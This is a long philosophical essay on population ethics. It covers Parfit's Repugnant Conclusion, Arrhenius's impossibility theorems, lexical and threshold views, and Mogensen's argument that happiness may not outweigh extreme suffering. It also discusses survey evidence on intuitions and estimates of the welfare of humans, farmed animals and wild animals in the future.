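On critical-range views, both steps hold, but they show only that Crowded is not worse than Flourishing. These views leave the two unranked, as does the procreation asymmetry, so their supporters have to give up the belief that Flourishing is better. Weighted and threshold views give the same ranking as the total view here, since nobody suffers. Negative utilitarianism ranks all three populations equally, which implies that B is not better than A+.

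The step from A+ to B is less safe than it looks. In the quick version, a hundred people lose nine tenths of their welfare so that 1,900 others can gain half a point each. In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) doubts that barely noticeable benefits could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world, however many people receive them. Thomas also denies that concern for equality requires such trades. On both the total view and the lexical view, an extra unit of welfare is equally valuable whoever receives it, but only on the total view can enough small gains always outweigh the loss.

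However, rejecting this step can also lead to very bad conclusions. Greaves describes a theory of Theodore Sider's that orders people with good lives from best off to worst off and divides each person's welfare by a larger number than the previous person's. If the divisors start at 1 and each is 1.1 times the one before, no number of people at +1 can be worth more than 11, while Flourishing is worth about 110. But the theory also ranks Jim at 100 and Bob at 20 (worth 118.2) above both of them at 61 (worth 116.5), although the equal outcome contains more welfare. Sider devised the theory only to show that a theory could count every additional good life as an improvement and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

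### An impossibility theorem

Arrhenius has six theorems, each showing that some set of plausible conditions is inconsistent. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of them. The fifth theorem uses these conditions:

- *Egalitarian dominance:* if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one whose members are better off is better.
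- *Dominance addition:* making everyone better off and adding people with good lives does not make an outcome worse.
- *Non-extreme priority:* lifting enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off that person is.
- *Non-elitism:* a slight loss to one person can be worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
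- *Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion:* some population of excellent lives is at least as good as some group of lives in torment combined with any number of barely good lives.

The first four conditions together rule out the last. We can see how by starting from Flourishing:

1. Raise all 100 people from 10 to 11. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.
2. Raise them again, to 12, and add 1,527 people at 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
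3. Lower ten of the newcomers from 1 to −50, one small step at a time, and lift 47 others to 12. By non-extreme priority, this is no worse.
4. Lower all 147 people at 12 to 2, again in small steps, and raise the remaining 1,470 newcomers from 1 to 2. By non-elitism, this is no worse.

We now have ten people at −50 and 1,617 at +2, and Flourishing cannot be at least as good as this. The figures 47 and 1,470 come from counting a point of welfare equally, whoever gets it. Someone who gives more weight to the worst off would need more people, but the argument works as long as some number is enough. It also works for any number of excellent lives and any number of lives in torment.

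| View | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Total view; weighted views | Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| Critical-level views, if barely good lives fall below the level; average and variable-value views | Dominance addition |
| Critical-range views; the asymmetry, if gains can make up for torment | Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, though they only leave the two futures unranked |
| Threshold views; the asymmetry, if gains cannot make up for torment | Non-extreme priority |
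| Negative utilitarianism | Egalitarian dominance and non-extreme priority |
| Lexical view | The assumption that small steps can lead from an excellent life to a barely good one |

People who reject dominance addition face another theorem. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) replaces dominance addition with *weak non-sadism*, which says that there is some number of terrible lives so large that adding them is never better than adding any number of people with good lives. This condition is very weak, but a critical level of 2 violates it. For example, a million lives at −50 score −52 million, while 52,000,001 lives at +1 score −52,000,001, which is worse.

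Thomas found a mistake in the proof of this sixth theorem and repaired it by slightly weakening the conclusion. In the repaired version, the people who exist either way may depend on how many lives are in torment and how bad those lives are. Thomas doubts that this makes the conclusion much less repugnant.

Arrhenius infers that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false, and worries that no moral theory can then be justified. His proof does not establish this further claim, because we may still have good reasons for choosing which belief to give up. Greaves points out that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives avoids the contradiction in every theorem, because the total view satisfies all the other conditions.

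Knutsson, whose view is suffering-focused, thinks the theorems pose no problem for him. Most of them assume that extra happiness for people who are already doing well can make up for someone else's suffering. He considers such trades immoral, so he doesn't see forbidding them as a flaw in a theory. His reply is consistent, but it shifts the disagreement to a single condition, non-extreme priority, and people who accept that condition will want an argument against it.

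Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels suggest a more drastic escape: B might be better than A+, and A+ at least as good as A, without B being better than A. We could then keep all our judgements about particular pairs. Arrhenius replies that the theorems can be rebuilt around what we ought to choose, without assuming that rankings carry over in this way. The result is then a situation in which every available option is wrong, rather than a contradiction.

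### Do welfare levels run in small steps?

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument break a large loss into many slight ones. This is possible only if a finite series of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a barely good one, an assumption that Thomas calls Small Steps. The assumption is false on the lexical view, because taking away mild pleasures one at a time never removes the value of friendship or autonomy, and losing the last of the higher goods is not a slight loss. The view therefore satisfies non-elitism and non-extreme priority whenever the loss is slight, yet still ranks Flourishing above any number of barely good lives.

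Arrhenius supports the assumption by arguing that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two, because lives probably don't differ in infinitely fine degrees. He thinks that if this is wrong, we can restrict the theorem to a finely spaced selection of levels. Thomas replies that this restriction assumes what is in question, because on the lexical view no such selection would connect the two kinds of life by small steps.

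Thomas also gives a better argument for Small Steps. Suppose that only pleasure matters. One life has a hundred years of intense pleasure and then a minute of feeling neither good nor bad. Another has one minute of the same pleasure and then a hundred neutral years. We can get from the first to the second by shortening the pleasure a millisecond at a time, which takes about three trillion steps, and each step is surely small. A hedonist will find this hard to resist. Someone who also values autonomy or friendship can more easily say that there is a break somewhere.

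Thomas, like Nebel, falls back on the idea that the break may be vague. In a toy theory, we count very good lives, subtract the number of very bad ones and use total welfare to settle ties. Some slight loss must take a life out of the "very good" category, but if the category is vague, no one can point to a loss that definitely does. No instance of non-elitism is then definitely false, which explains why the condition is so tempting even if it is false. The toy theory is unattractive because one very good life cancels one very bad life, however horrible, and Thomas admits that such models do not look promising.

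Risk makes the lexical view harder to defend. Let Z be a large population of barely good lives and Z+ a population ten times as large. Suppose we can either have Z+ for certain or take a gamble that gives a minute chance of a population of excellent lives and otherwise produces Z. Thomas finds it hard to deny that Z+ is better if the chance is small enough. Suppose it is better when the chance is one in a hundred. The gap in value between the excellent population and Z must then be less than a hundred times the gap between Z+ and Z. If each extra barely good life adds at least as much value as the one before, as Parfit's late version of the view seems to imply, a population a trillion times larger than Z+ will be better than the excellent one.

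Nebel's version avoids this by not ranking the certain option as better, even at odds of one in a trillion trillion. Some variants of Arrhenius's theorems are about ranking risky prospects and do not need Small Steps, so they apply to lexical views too.

### Is the Repugnant Conclusion a fair test?

Philosophers have mostly used the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to prefer other theories to the total view. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argue that it cannot provide one. Their argument, as summarised by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), is that whatever is repugnant about Parfit's example is also present when we add lives to a population that our choice does not affect. If so, the average view and others that supposedly avoid the conclusion imply it too.

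The average view can even favour adding people in torment. Suppose a million background lives have an average welfare of zero. Adding Flourishing raises the average to about 0.0010, while adding Crowded and Hellish together raises it to about 0.0015. The variable-value formula used earlier gives the same ranking. A critical level of 2 does not, because background lives don't affect Crowded's score of −2,000. The argument therefore damages views that depend on averages, but this example does not show that every alternative to the total view has the same problem.

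Zuber and colleagues' article, published in the journal *Utilitas*, is a joint statement with 29 authors, including Broome, Greaves, Gustafsson, MacAskill, Ord and Tarsney. They agree on three claims:

- The fact that a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that the theory is inadequate.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
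- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The statement does not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view or any population policy. It also takes no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. MacAskill could therefore sign it and later design the saturation view partly to avoid the conclusion.

Writers accept these claims for different reasons. Some, like Huemer, distrust our intuitions about huge numbers. Some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. Late in his career, Parfit called his own earlier reasoning a mistake, writing that we cannot "reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

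Another response is that a theory with a repugnant implication may never recommend anything repugnant in practice, because the enormous population required could not exist. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that, given the facts of climate change, all axiologies might agree on a particular policy. This is less reassuring for choices about the far future, because Bostrom's estimates allow for almost unimaginably large populations and the theories already disagree about whether extinction would be a loss.

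### Which conclusions involve suffering

The *Utilitas* statement discusses only the Repugnant Conclusion, which does not require anyone to suffer. The agreement it records does not extend to more disturbing variants. Arrhenius notes that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they give suffering more weight than happiness. Threshold views do this. Extra weight alone does not rule out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since enough barely good lives would still outweigh the torment.

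| Unwelcome conclusion | Example | Does it involve torment? | Views that imply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repugnant Conclusion | Crowded is better than Flourishing | No | Total, weighted and threshold |
| Very Repugnant Conclusion | Crowded and Hellish together are better than Flourishing | Yes | Total and weighted |
| Sadistic Conclusion | Adding Hellish to 100 lives at +10 is better than adding Crowded to them | Yes | Critical-level, average and variable-value |
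| Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion | Hellish is better than 501 lives at −1 | Yes | Total, weighted, critical-level, critical-range and negative utilitarianism, and the asymmetry if gains can make up for torment |
| Greedy neutrality | Flourishing plus 1,321 lives at +1 is no better than Hellish | Yes | Critical-range, and the asymmetry if gains can make up for torment |
| Indifference to happiness | Flourishing is no better than Empty | No | Negative utilitarianism |

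*The examples use the simplest version of each view, with a critical level of 2 or a range from 0 to 2. A weighted view may need more barely good lives. "Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion" is the name that Thornley uses.*

Every view either appears somewhere in the table or depends on a disputed assumption about welfare, so a counterexample alone cannot refute one view in favour of another. We have to compare how bad the implications are, how far we trust our reactions to them and what positive reasons support each theory. We are poor at judging lives with welfare close to zero. Our reaction to Crowded depends on such judgements and our reaction to Hellish does not, so conclusions that involve torment should probably count for more.

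They also matter more for realistic choices. Few people expect a future exactly like Crowded, but a large and mostly happy future could easily resemble Mixed. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion does not settle how to judge such a future. Most of the views that avoid it still rank Mixed above Empty with the numbers used here, as the total view does. Anyone who ranks Mixed below Empty has to deny that a hundred very happy lives can make up for one life of torment.

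## Can happiness outweigh extreme suffering?

To rank Mixed above Empty, we have to believe that creating happy people is good in itself and that enough happy lives can make up for one life of torment. William MacAskill defends the first belief. If creating a life of suffering is bad, he asks, why isn't creating a flourishing life good? He thinks any argument for one claim would also support the other. He also asks us to imagine happy children who grow up to live rewarding lives, and expects us to agree that their existence makes the world at least a little better.

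Vinding replies that some arguments count against creating miserable people without counting in favour of creating happy ones, such as his point that nobody misses the happiness of a person who never exists. He also points out that MacAskill's children already exist, so we can want their happiness to continue and still see no value in creating more children like them. This is a fair criticism of MacAskill's example, but it gives no reason to doubt his view if we imagine the children before they were conceived and still think the world would be better with them in it.

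Vinding's more important point is that even if MacAskill is right about happy lives, Mixed could still be worse than Empty. Happy lives might be good, and more of them better, without any number of them making up for torment. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives this conclusion from assumptions many people accept, although he doesn't endorse it.

### Mogensen's argument

The argument involves good lives, tortured lives and lives that are almost but not quite worth living. As in the five futures, we can label a tortured life −50 and a life just below zero −1. These numbers are only labels here. If we added them up, 51 lives at −1 would be worse than one at −50, and the argument could not begin. It has two main premises:

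- *The torture premise:* some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives at −1.
- *The outweighing premise:* however many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lives at −1 along with them is worse than adding nobody.

The torture premise contradicts the Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion, which Mogensen calls the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. According to the version he discusses, a vast number of lives with welfare just below zero would be worse than ten billion people living in "unalloyed excruciating agony".

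Mogensen also assumes separability, transitivity and completeness. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Completeness means that of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. The argument then has four steps:

1. One tortured life is worse than any number of lives at −1. Suppose instead that it were no worse than a million of them. By separability, we could replace ten billion tortured lives one at a time, each with a million lives at −1, and never improve the outcome. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than 10¹⁶ lives at −1, which contradicts the torture premise.
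2. Take the hundred happy lives in Flourishing. By the outweighing premise, there is some number of lives at −1, perhaps 10,000, such that adding both groups is worse than adding nobody.
3. Replace those 10,000 lives with one tortured life. By step 1 and separability, the outcome is now even worse.
4. By transitivity, adding a hundred happy lives and one tortured life is worse than adding nobody, so Mixed is worse than Empty.

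The same steps work for any number of happy lives, however blissful. They lead to the central claim of a threshold view, that no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently extreme suffering. Mogensen calls this view *lexical threshold negative utilitarianism*, although one can accept it without being a utilitarian.

### What rejecting a premise costs

The total view implies the Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion, so it is inconsistent with the torture premise. Tim Mulgan finds that conclusion at least as repugnant as Parfit's original, but Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they cannot see what is repugnant about it. Mogensen suggests that his argument may be a reason to accept the Mirrored Repugnant Conclusion and to be more forgiving of the total view and critical-level views.

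We could instead say that the tortured lives and a large enough number of lives at −1 are incomparable. If we also think that adding a bad life always makes an outcome worse, this means giving up completeness. But it leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose that adding ten billion tortured lives and many blissful ones left the world no worse. By the outweighing premise, this would be better than adding the same blissful lives with enough lives at −1. By separability we can ignore the blissful lives, so the tortured lives would be better than the lives at −1. This contradicts the claim that they are incomparable, so the supposition must be false. Sudden extinction would therefore not be worse than a future with that many tortured lives, however much bliss the future also contained.

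Giving up completeness while keeping the torture premise does not help much either. Only step 1 uses completeness, to get from a large number of tortured lives to a single one. Without it, we can still show that no amount of happiness makes up for some large number of tortured lives. This result is weaker, but if that number is ten billion, it is only one in a billion billion of the roughly 10²⁸ future people we should expect, according to an estimate Mogensen cites.

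Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability almost as compelling.

This leaves the outweighing premise, which lexical total utilitarianism rejects. On that view, a life just below zero has welfare (0, −1), because it goes badly only in minor ways. Adding n such lives to Flourishing gives a total of (1,000, −n), which is better than (0, 0) however large n is. The view still ranks Mixed above Empty. It also satisfies the torture premise, because torture damages the things that matter most, and no number of lives at (0, −1) is as bad as one at (−50, 0).

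But on the simplest version, a single excellent life can justify creating any number of people whose lives are not worth living, though only slightly bad, even if none of them benefits from the excellent life. Mogensen notes that philosophers have rarely discussed the outweighing premise directly, so their opinions about it may be less settled. He thinks his argument might make them more willing to reject it.

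The outweighing premise also affects how we judge the world today. There are about 10¹⁶ ants alive, and a cod may leave a million or more young, almost all of which die before they can reproduce. Mogensen thinks a painful death may outweigh anything good in such short lives. These lives might be only slightly bad, since they are brief and many of the animals may be barely conscious when they die. But if the premise is true, their number could easily make the world bad on balance. Southan adds in *Summary: The weight of suffering* that it might then be better for all sentient life to end.

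If the premise is false, an optimist can say that no number of slightly bad animal lives outweighs the value of the best human lives. This defence is less convincing for farm animals. Mogensen cites two economists, F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who conclude that caged hens, veal calves and most pigs have lives that are not worth living. It is hard to believe that everything wrong with those lives is minor.

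### Does a threshold make extinction desirable?

Mogensen thinks the most serious drawback of accepting a threshold is that it seems to favour extinction. If humanity continues, someone will almost certainly have a life below the threshold, and no amount of happiness could make up for it. He offers two partial answers. The threshold might be so low that we can reasonably doubt whether anyone will ever fall below it. And a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what we should do, so we may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

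In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding argues that a threshold need not favour extinction. Mogensen reaches his conclusion by comparing tortured lives only with happy ones. But killing people, violating their rights or frustrating their deepest wishes may also be as bad as extreme suffering, in which case a violent extinction could be worse than survival.

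Like Knutsson, Vinding thinks that extinction might lead to more suffering than survival. He adds that humanity might abolish suffering, and that if all sentient life ended but later evolved again, hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering could follow, perhaps on many planets.

Finally, Vinding questions whether extinction would be bad if everyone chose not to have children. Nobody would be murdered, and fewer people would die in total because fewer would be born. He suggests that evolution may have biased us towards continued existence, which would make our horror at an empty world unreliable.

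Vinding's point about killing explains how someone who accepts a threshold can oppose a massacre, but it doesn't apply to a peaceful extinction. The hope that humanity will reduce suffering rests on a prediction that could be wrong. Some people are convinced that a long and happy future, even with one tortured life in it, would be better than a peaceful end, and Vinding can only ask them to doubt that conviction.

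Vinding and Mogensen also disagree about what *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* shows. Mogensen imagines that the suffering child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her, but that rescuing her would destroy it. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Vinding objects, as he did to Ord's utopia, that it would be fairer to ask whether to create the city and the child in the first place. He adds that the child's misery is far from the worst possible, so a threshold could lie at much more severe suffering.

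### From torture to discomfort in small steps

Another objection to thresholds is aimed directly at the torture premise. A thousand lives at −49 are each almost as bad as one life at −50, so together they seem clearly worse than that one life. A million lives at −48 seem worse again. After 49 such steps we reach 10¹⁴⁷ lives at −1, and by transitivity they are worse than the single life at −50. To keep the torture premise, we have to say that some life in this series is so bad that no number of slightly better lives would be worse. We can make the steps smaller, or use pains instead of whole lives and move gradually from torture to mild discomfort.

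Someone who accepts every step cannot keep the threshold below zero. If 10¹⁴⁷ lives at −1 are worse than a tortured life, and no amount of happiness can make up for the tortured life, then no amount can make up for the 10¹⁴⁷ lives. But if a million happy lives could make up for one life at −1, then 10¹⁵³ happy lives could make up for all of them. To avoid this contradiction, they would have to say that no amount of happiness can make up for even one life at −1, which puts the threshold at zero.

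Rejecting a step also has strange results. Suppose the threshold is at −40, so that no number of happy lives can make up for a life at or below that level. A future with a billion happy people and one person at −39.9 might then be better than extinction, while a future with a billion billion happy people and one person at −40 would be worse, even though that person is hardly worse off than the one at −39.9.

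Nebel and Thomas defend the lexical view by appealing to vagueness. Defenders of thresholds can likewise say that the point at which suffering becomes too bad for happiness to outweigh is vague. Vagueness explains why every step is tempting, but not why such a small difference in suffering should matter so much, wherever the boundary is.

We could also say that at some point in the series, the larger group of milder lives is neither better nor worse than the smaller group of harsher ones. Then there is no step at which the milder lives suddenly become better. But this conflicts with completeness, and Mogensen's argument still implies that extinction would be no worse than a blissful future with enough tortured lives.

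A third reply is that the amount of happiness needed to make up for suffering rises faster and faster as the suffering approaches the threshold. If the threshold is −40, for example, a life at −s might require 1,000 / (40 − s) happy lives. That comes to 100 happy lives at −30, 1,000 at −39 and a million at −39.999. At −40, no number is enough. This version avoids a jump from a modest number to infinity, but its defenders still have to explain why the final, tiny increase in suffering matters more than any amount of happiness. If the explanation is that suffering feels vastly worse near the threshold, then the steps there are not really small.

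A very high exchange rate may have the same practical implications as a threshold. In Althaus and Gloor's example, a future has ten billion happy lives for each unhappy one. Someone who requires a trillion happy lives to make up for each unhappy one will think this future is worse than nothing. Someone who believes that no number is enough will agree, but will also have to defend a threshold.

We can also test our intuitions by imagining that we will live through every life in the world, one after another. Would you accept 70 years of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of bliss afterwards? If not, you have some reason to doubt that other people's happiness can make up for torture. But your answer might differ for 70 minutes of torture, and a threshold based only on intensity would treat both cases alike. People also probably can't picture either the torture or billions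 of years of bliss well enough to choose reliably.

### What surveys have found

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put questions like these to the public in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, they asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some with feelings similar to falling in love and the others with feelings similar to being tortured, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than not. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Another group, asked a similar question about the share of time that each person spends happy, gave almost the same answer. The analysis covered 474 people in all.

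Participants may have wanted more happiness because torture seems more intense than falling in love. To check this, the researchers described mild happiness and unhappiness to 278 people and told them the two were equally intense. The average share of happy people that participants required fell to about 62 per cent, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one.

In another experiment, 356 people used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. The last column of the table shows what the total view would require if we took the scale literally, with mild feelings at 1 and extreme feelings at 100.

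| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required by the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | Over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | Over 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | Over 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | Over 50% |

These averages don't suggest that most people believe in a threshold, since someone who thinks happiness can never outweigh extreme suffering should answer 100 per cent. But they are hard to interpret as considered judgements of how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering. On average, participants would accept a world in which 82 people in every hundred feel slightly better than neutral and 18 endure the worst suffering imaginable. Its total welfare for every hundred people is 82 − 1,800 = −1,718. The answers changed far less than the intensities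 did, which suggests that many participants were not using the scale to weigh happiness against suffering.

Answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. Caviola and colleagues describe a study in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. The question was about what participants would do, so they may have been unwilling to harm someone rather than convinced that the result would be bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that when Caviola's team asked about pushing a button to create a new world, people wanted roughly a hundred happy people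 for each unhappy one.

When the question was about adding one person, by contrast, participants thought that an extremely happy person made a world better and an extremely unhappy person made it worse by about the same amount, whether the world was empty or already contained ten billion people. MacAskill mentions this finding in his discussion of happy lives, and it is evidence against the idea that most people accept the procreation asymmetry. Similarly, in an earlier survey by Dean Spears, only 15 per cent of participants thought that a child's future suffering, but not its future happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision about whether to have it.

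Vinding replies that other results in the same paper show people giving more weight to suffering. In one experiment, 789 participants chose between a smaller civilisation and one ten times as large. When everyone in both civilisations was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone in both was unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The researchers told participants to assume there would be no overpopulation, but several still mentioned overcrowding, so concern about overcrowding, rather than views about happiness, may explain the preference for the smaller happy civilisation.

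People often respond poorly to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues mention a well-known study in which people would pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In their own experiments, participants on average thought that a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 would be better with another 1,000 people at −90, apparently because this improves the average. Yet when asked in general terms whether it was good to add unhappy people who were less miserable than the average, participants said it was bad. Two reviewers assessed the paper for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. According to Reinstein's summary, one pointed out that in another experiment, fewer than half of the participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness.

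The other reviewer, Stijn Bruers, doubts the first experiments show that people give suffering extra weight. The researchers asked how many happy people would make a world good overall, but not how many unhappy people would make it bad. If participants had answered 75 per cent to both questions, they would be treating happiness and suffering symmetrically and judging a wide range of worlds in between as neither good nor bad.

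The average also hides disagreement among participants. When happiness and suffering were equally intense, the most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what the total view implies. The average was higher because other participants wanted much more happiness. It would therefore be misleading to say that people in general think suffering matters about one and a half times as much as happiness.

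Few participants can have experienced anything close to −100 or +100, so even a carefully worded survey would mostly record guesses about what such lives are like. A survey can still test a philosopher's claim that a view is common sense, and these results count against calling either the procreation asymmetry or a threshold common sense. They are much weaker evidence that happiness really can make up for torture.

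## How much happiness and suffering the future may hold

Even if we agree that three happy lives make up for one life of torment, we can't tell whether the future is worth having until we know roughly how many of each it will contain. On the total view, we need to estimate the overall balance of happiness and suffering. On a threshold view, we need to estimate how many lives will fall below the threshold if humanity survives and how many if it doesn't. These are questions of fact, but the only evidence comes from one planet over a short stretch of its history.

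### People today

Most people say they are fairly content. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite surveys and studies that ask people how they feel from day to day. These suggest that positive emotions are more common than negative ones. They add that few people end their lives (suicide accounts for 1.7 per cent of deaths in the United States). Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human welfare is positive overall on most views that add up welfare.

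The suicide figure is weak evidence. Evolution would have given us a strong fear of death whether or not our lives were good, many religions forbid suicide, and people who find their own lives miserable may carry on for the sake of their families. Surveys are limited too, because if someone rates their life at 4 out of 10, we know they think it could be better, but not whether it is above or below the zero level. Averages also don't show how bad the worst lives are, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that intense suffering among the worst off could outweigh the contentment of the majority.

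It is also unclear how much happier progress has made people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point to falling violence and growing cooperation, but note that reported happiness has lately risen very little, if at all, and that mental health problems have become more common. They expect people to put more effort into mental health as more basic problems recede, perhaps with the help of genetic engineering.

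### Farmed animals

According to 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming*, farms hold about 24 billion chickens at any one time, or roughly three for every person, along with 1.5 billion cattle and a billion pigs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 13 farmed fish for every person. They report that 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, and they think the average life there is probably not worth living.

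The economists Norwood and Lusk gave a more detailed assessment in their book *Compassion, by the Pound*. Norwood scored the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10, and later explained his scores in an exchange that Knutsson (2013) published.

| Product | Animal raised for the product | Breeding animal |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | 8 |
| Milk | 4 | – |
| Chicken meat | 3 | −4 |
| Cage-free eggs | 2 | 3 |
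| Pork | −2 | −7 |
| Caged eggs | −8 | 3 |
| Veal | −8 | – |

The most contentious score is the 3 for broilers, chickens raised for meat. Norwood told Knutsson that the scores were "little more than judgment calls" and that slaughter had hardly affected them, because even a very painful death is over quickly. But broilers live for only a month or two, so transport and slaughter take up a larger share of their lives than of a cow's. Norwood said he had tried to account for this but couldn't say how much he had adjusted the score. He scored the broilers' parents far lower because farmers keep them half-starved.

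Others think Norwood was much too generous. *How important is animal welfare as an issue?* describes the life of a typical broiler as "extremely bad". Breeders have selected these birds to grow so fast that many become lame, and farmers often give each one less than a square foot of space. Asking whether a vet would recommend putting down a pet chicken in the same condition could make the question less subjective. This test could still miss some bad lives, since owners may keep a pet alive when its life is slightly worse than nothing.

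Because chickens are so numerous, a small change in their scores can reverse the overall result. Suppose that all ten billion of the world's broilers score 3 and that seven billion laying hens, the low end of 80,000 Hours' estimate, all live in cages and score −8. Their total is 30 − 56 = −26 billion. If half the hens were out of cages and scored 2, the total would be +9 billion. If the broilers also scored −3 instead of 3, the total would fall to −51 billion. These sums apply American scores to the whole world and give every chicken the same weight, so they don't establish the true balance, but they show why the disagreement about broilers matters.

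Espinosa and Treich (2024), in *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, calculate how a government that cares about animals should tax meat. On the total view, it should subsidise meat from animals whose lives are worth living and tax meat from the rest. On Norwood's scores, it would subsidise chicken meat. On the average view, it should tax all meat as long as people live better than farm animals, because even a contented animal then lowers the average. Espinosa and Treich calculate much higher taxes for chickens and pigs than for cows, high enough to make the most intensive farms unprofitable.

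### Wild animals

Wild animals outnumber both people and farm animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They lean towards thinking that total welfare in the wild is negative, mainly because so many small animals die young. We may overlook this because we tend to picture large mammals, whose lives are relatively good.

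Norwood and Lusk, quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, call it "foolish romanticism" to believe that all domesticated animals have worse lives than wild ones. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill said that he really didn't know whether wild animals have good or bad lives, and that any verdict on the world as a whole depends heavily on which creatures are conscious.

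The balance of happiness and suffering also depends on how much weight we give to small animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model of a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space. The future came out positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. To see why, suppose there are a thousand wild animals for each human, each with a ten-thousandth as many neurons, and that before weighting each human life is worth +1 and each animal life −1. Weighted by neurons, the animals together count for −0.1, so the total is 0.9. With square roots, each animal counts for a hundredth as much as a human, so the animals together count for −10 and the total is −9. Nobody knows which rule, if either, is right.

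The ratio of wild animals to humans will probably fall, as it has in the past, and our descendants might use biotechnology to make life in the wild less painful. But many conservationists would oppose such interference with nature, and space settlement could enormously increase the number of wild animals. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people will carry wildlife to a million planets like ours adds, in expectation, as many wild animals as there are on Earth.

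### The case for optimism

Extrapolating from today's world may not be a good method. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people in the distant past who extrapolated from their own world might not have known that there was a universe to settle, or considered that animals matter. So Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ask, more abstractly, what the powerful beings of the future will want.

Future agents might want roughly what we would want after careful reflection, something unrelated, or the exact opposite. Very few possible goals involve seeking out precisely what we think is bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future agents to put far more effort into creating things we would value than things we would hate. William MacAskill similarly argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely bad things.

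Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think values may improve. People have extended moral concern to more and more groups, and future agents will probably know more and have more time to think. Substitutes for meat may become cheaper than meat, so that people could give it up without sacrifice. A civilisation that has survived long enough to reach other stars must be fairly good at cooperation, which usually benefits everyone involved.

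All this mainly benefits the powerful, but the future may contain far more powerless beings, such as farm animals and digital workers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that most agents might not care about these beings and might harm them while pursuing other goals. They reply that a small amount of kindness could still outweigh widespread indifference, because minds designed to be as happy as possible would contain much more happiness than minds designed to be useful would happen to contain.

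For example, suppose a civilisation uses 990 units of energy on digital workers, nine on minds designed for bliss and one on minds designed for agony. Each unit used on the workers causes one unit of suffering as a by-product, and each unit used on the designed minds produces 1,000 units of happiness or suffering. Happiness then exceeds suffering by 9,000 − 1,000 − 990 = 7,010 units, although 99 per cent of the energy goes to miserable workers.

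The result depends on how many people care enough to create blissful minds. If nobody does, the total is negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether our descendants would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they would cause. They assume that 40 times as many resources will go towards aims we would endorse as towards their opposites. This ratio is a guess, and if it were 10 to 1, with their other figures unchanged, their answer would reverse.

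Overall, they think settling space would be bad in expectation only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things. They are cautious about this, and say the future looks positive on a majority, though not an overwhelming majority, of the views they consider.

### Reasons for doubt

The argument from motives is about what people intend, but much of the worst suffering today, including that of farmed animals, is a by-product. In the digital workers example, the optimistic result came entirely from the blissful minds, and nothing comparable exists today; nobody runs farms just to make chickens happy, for instance.

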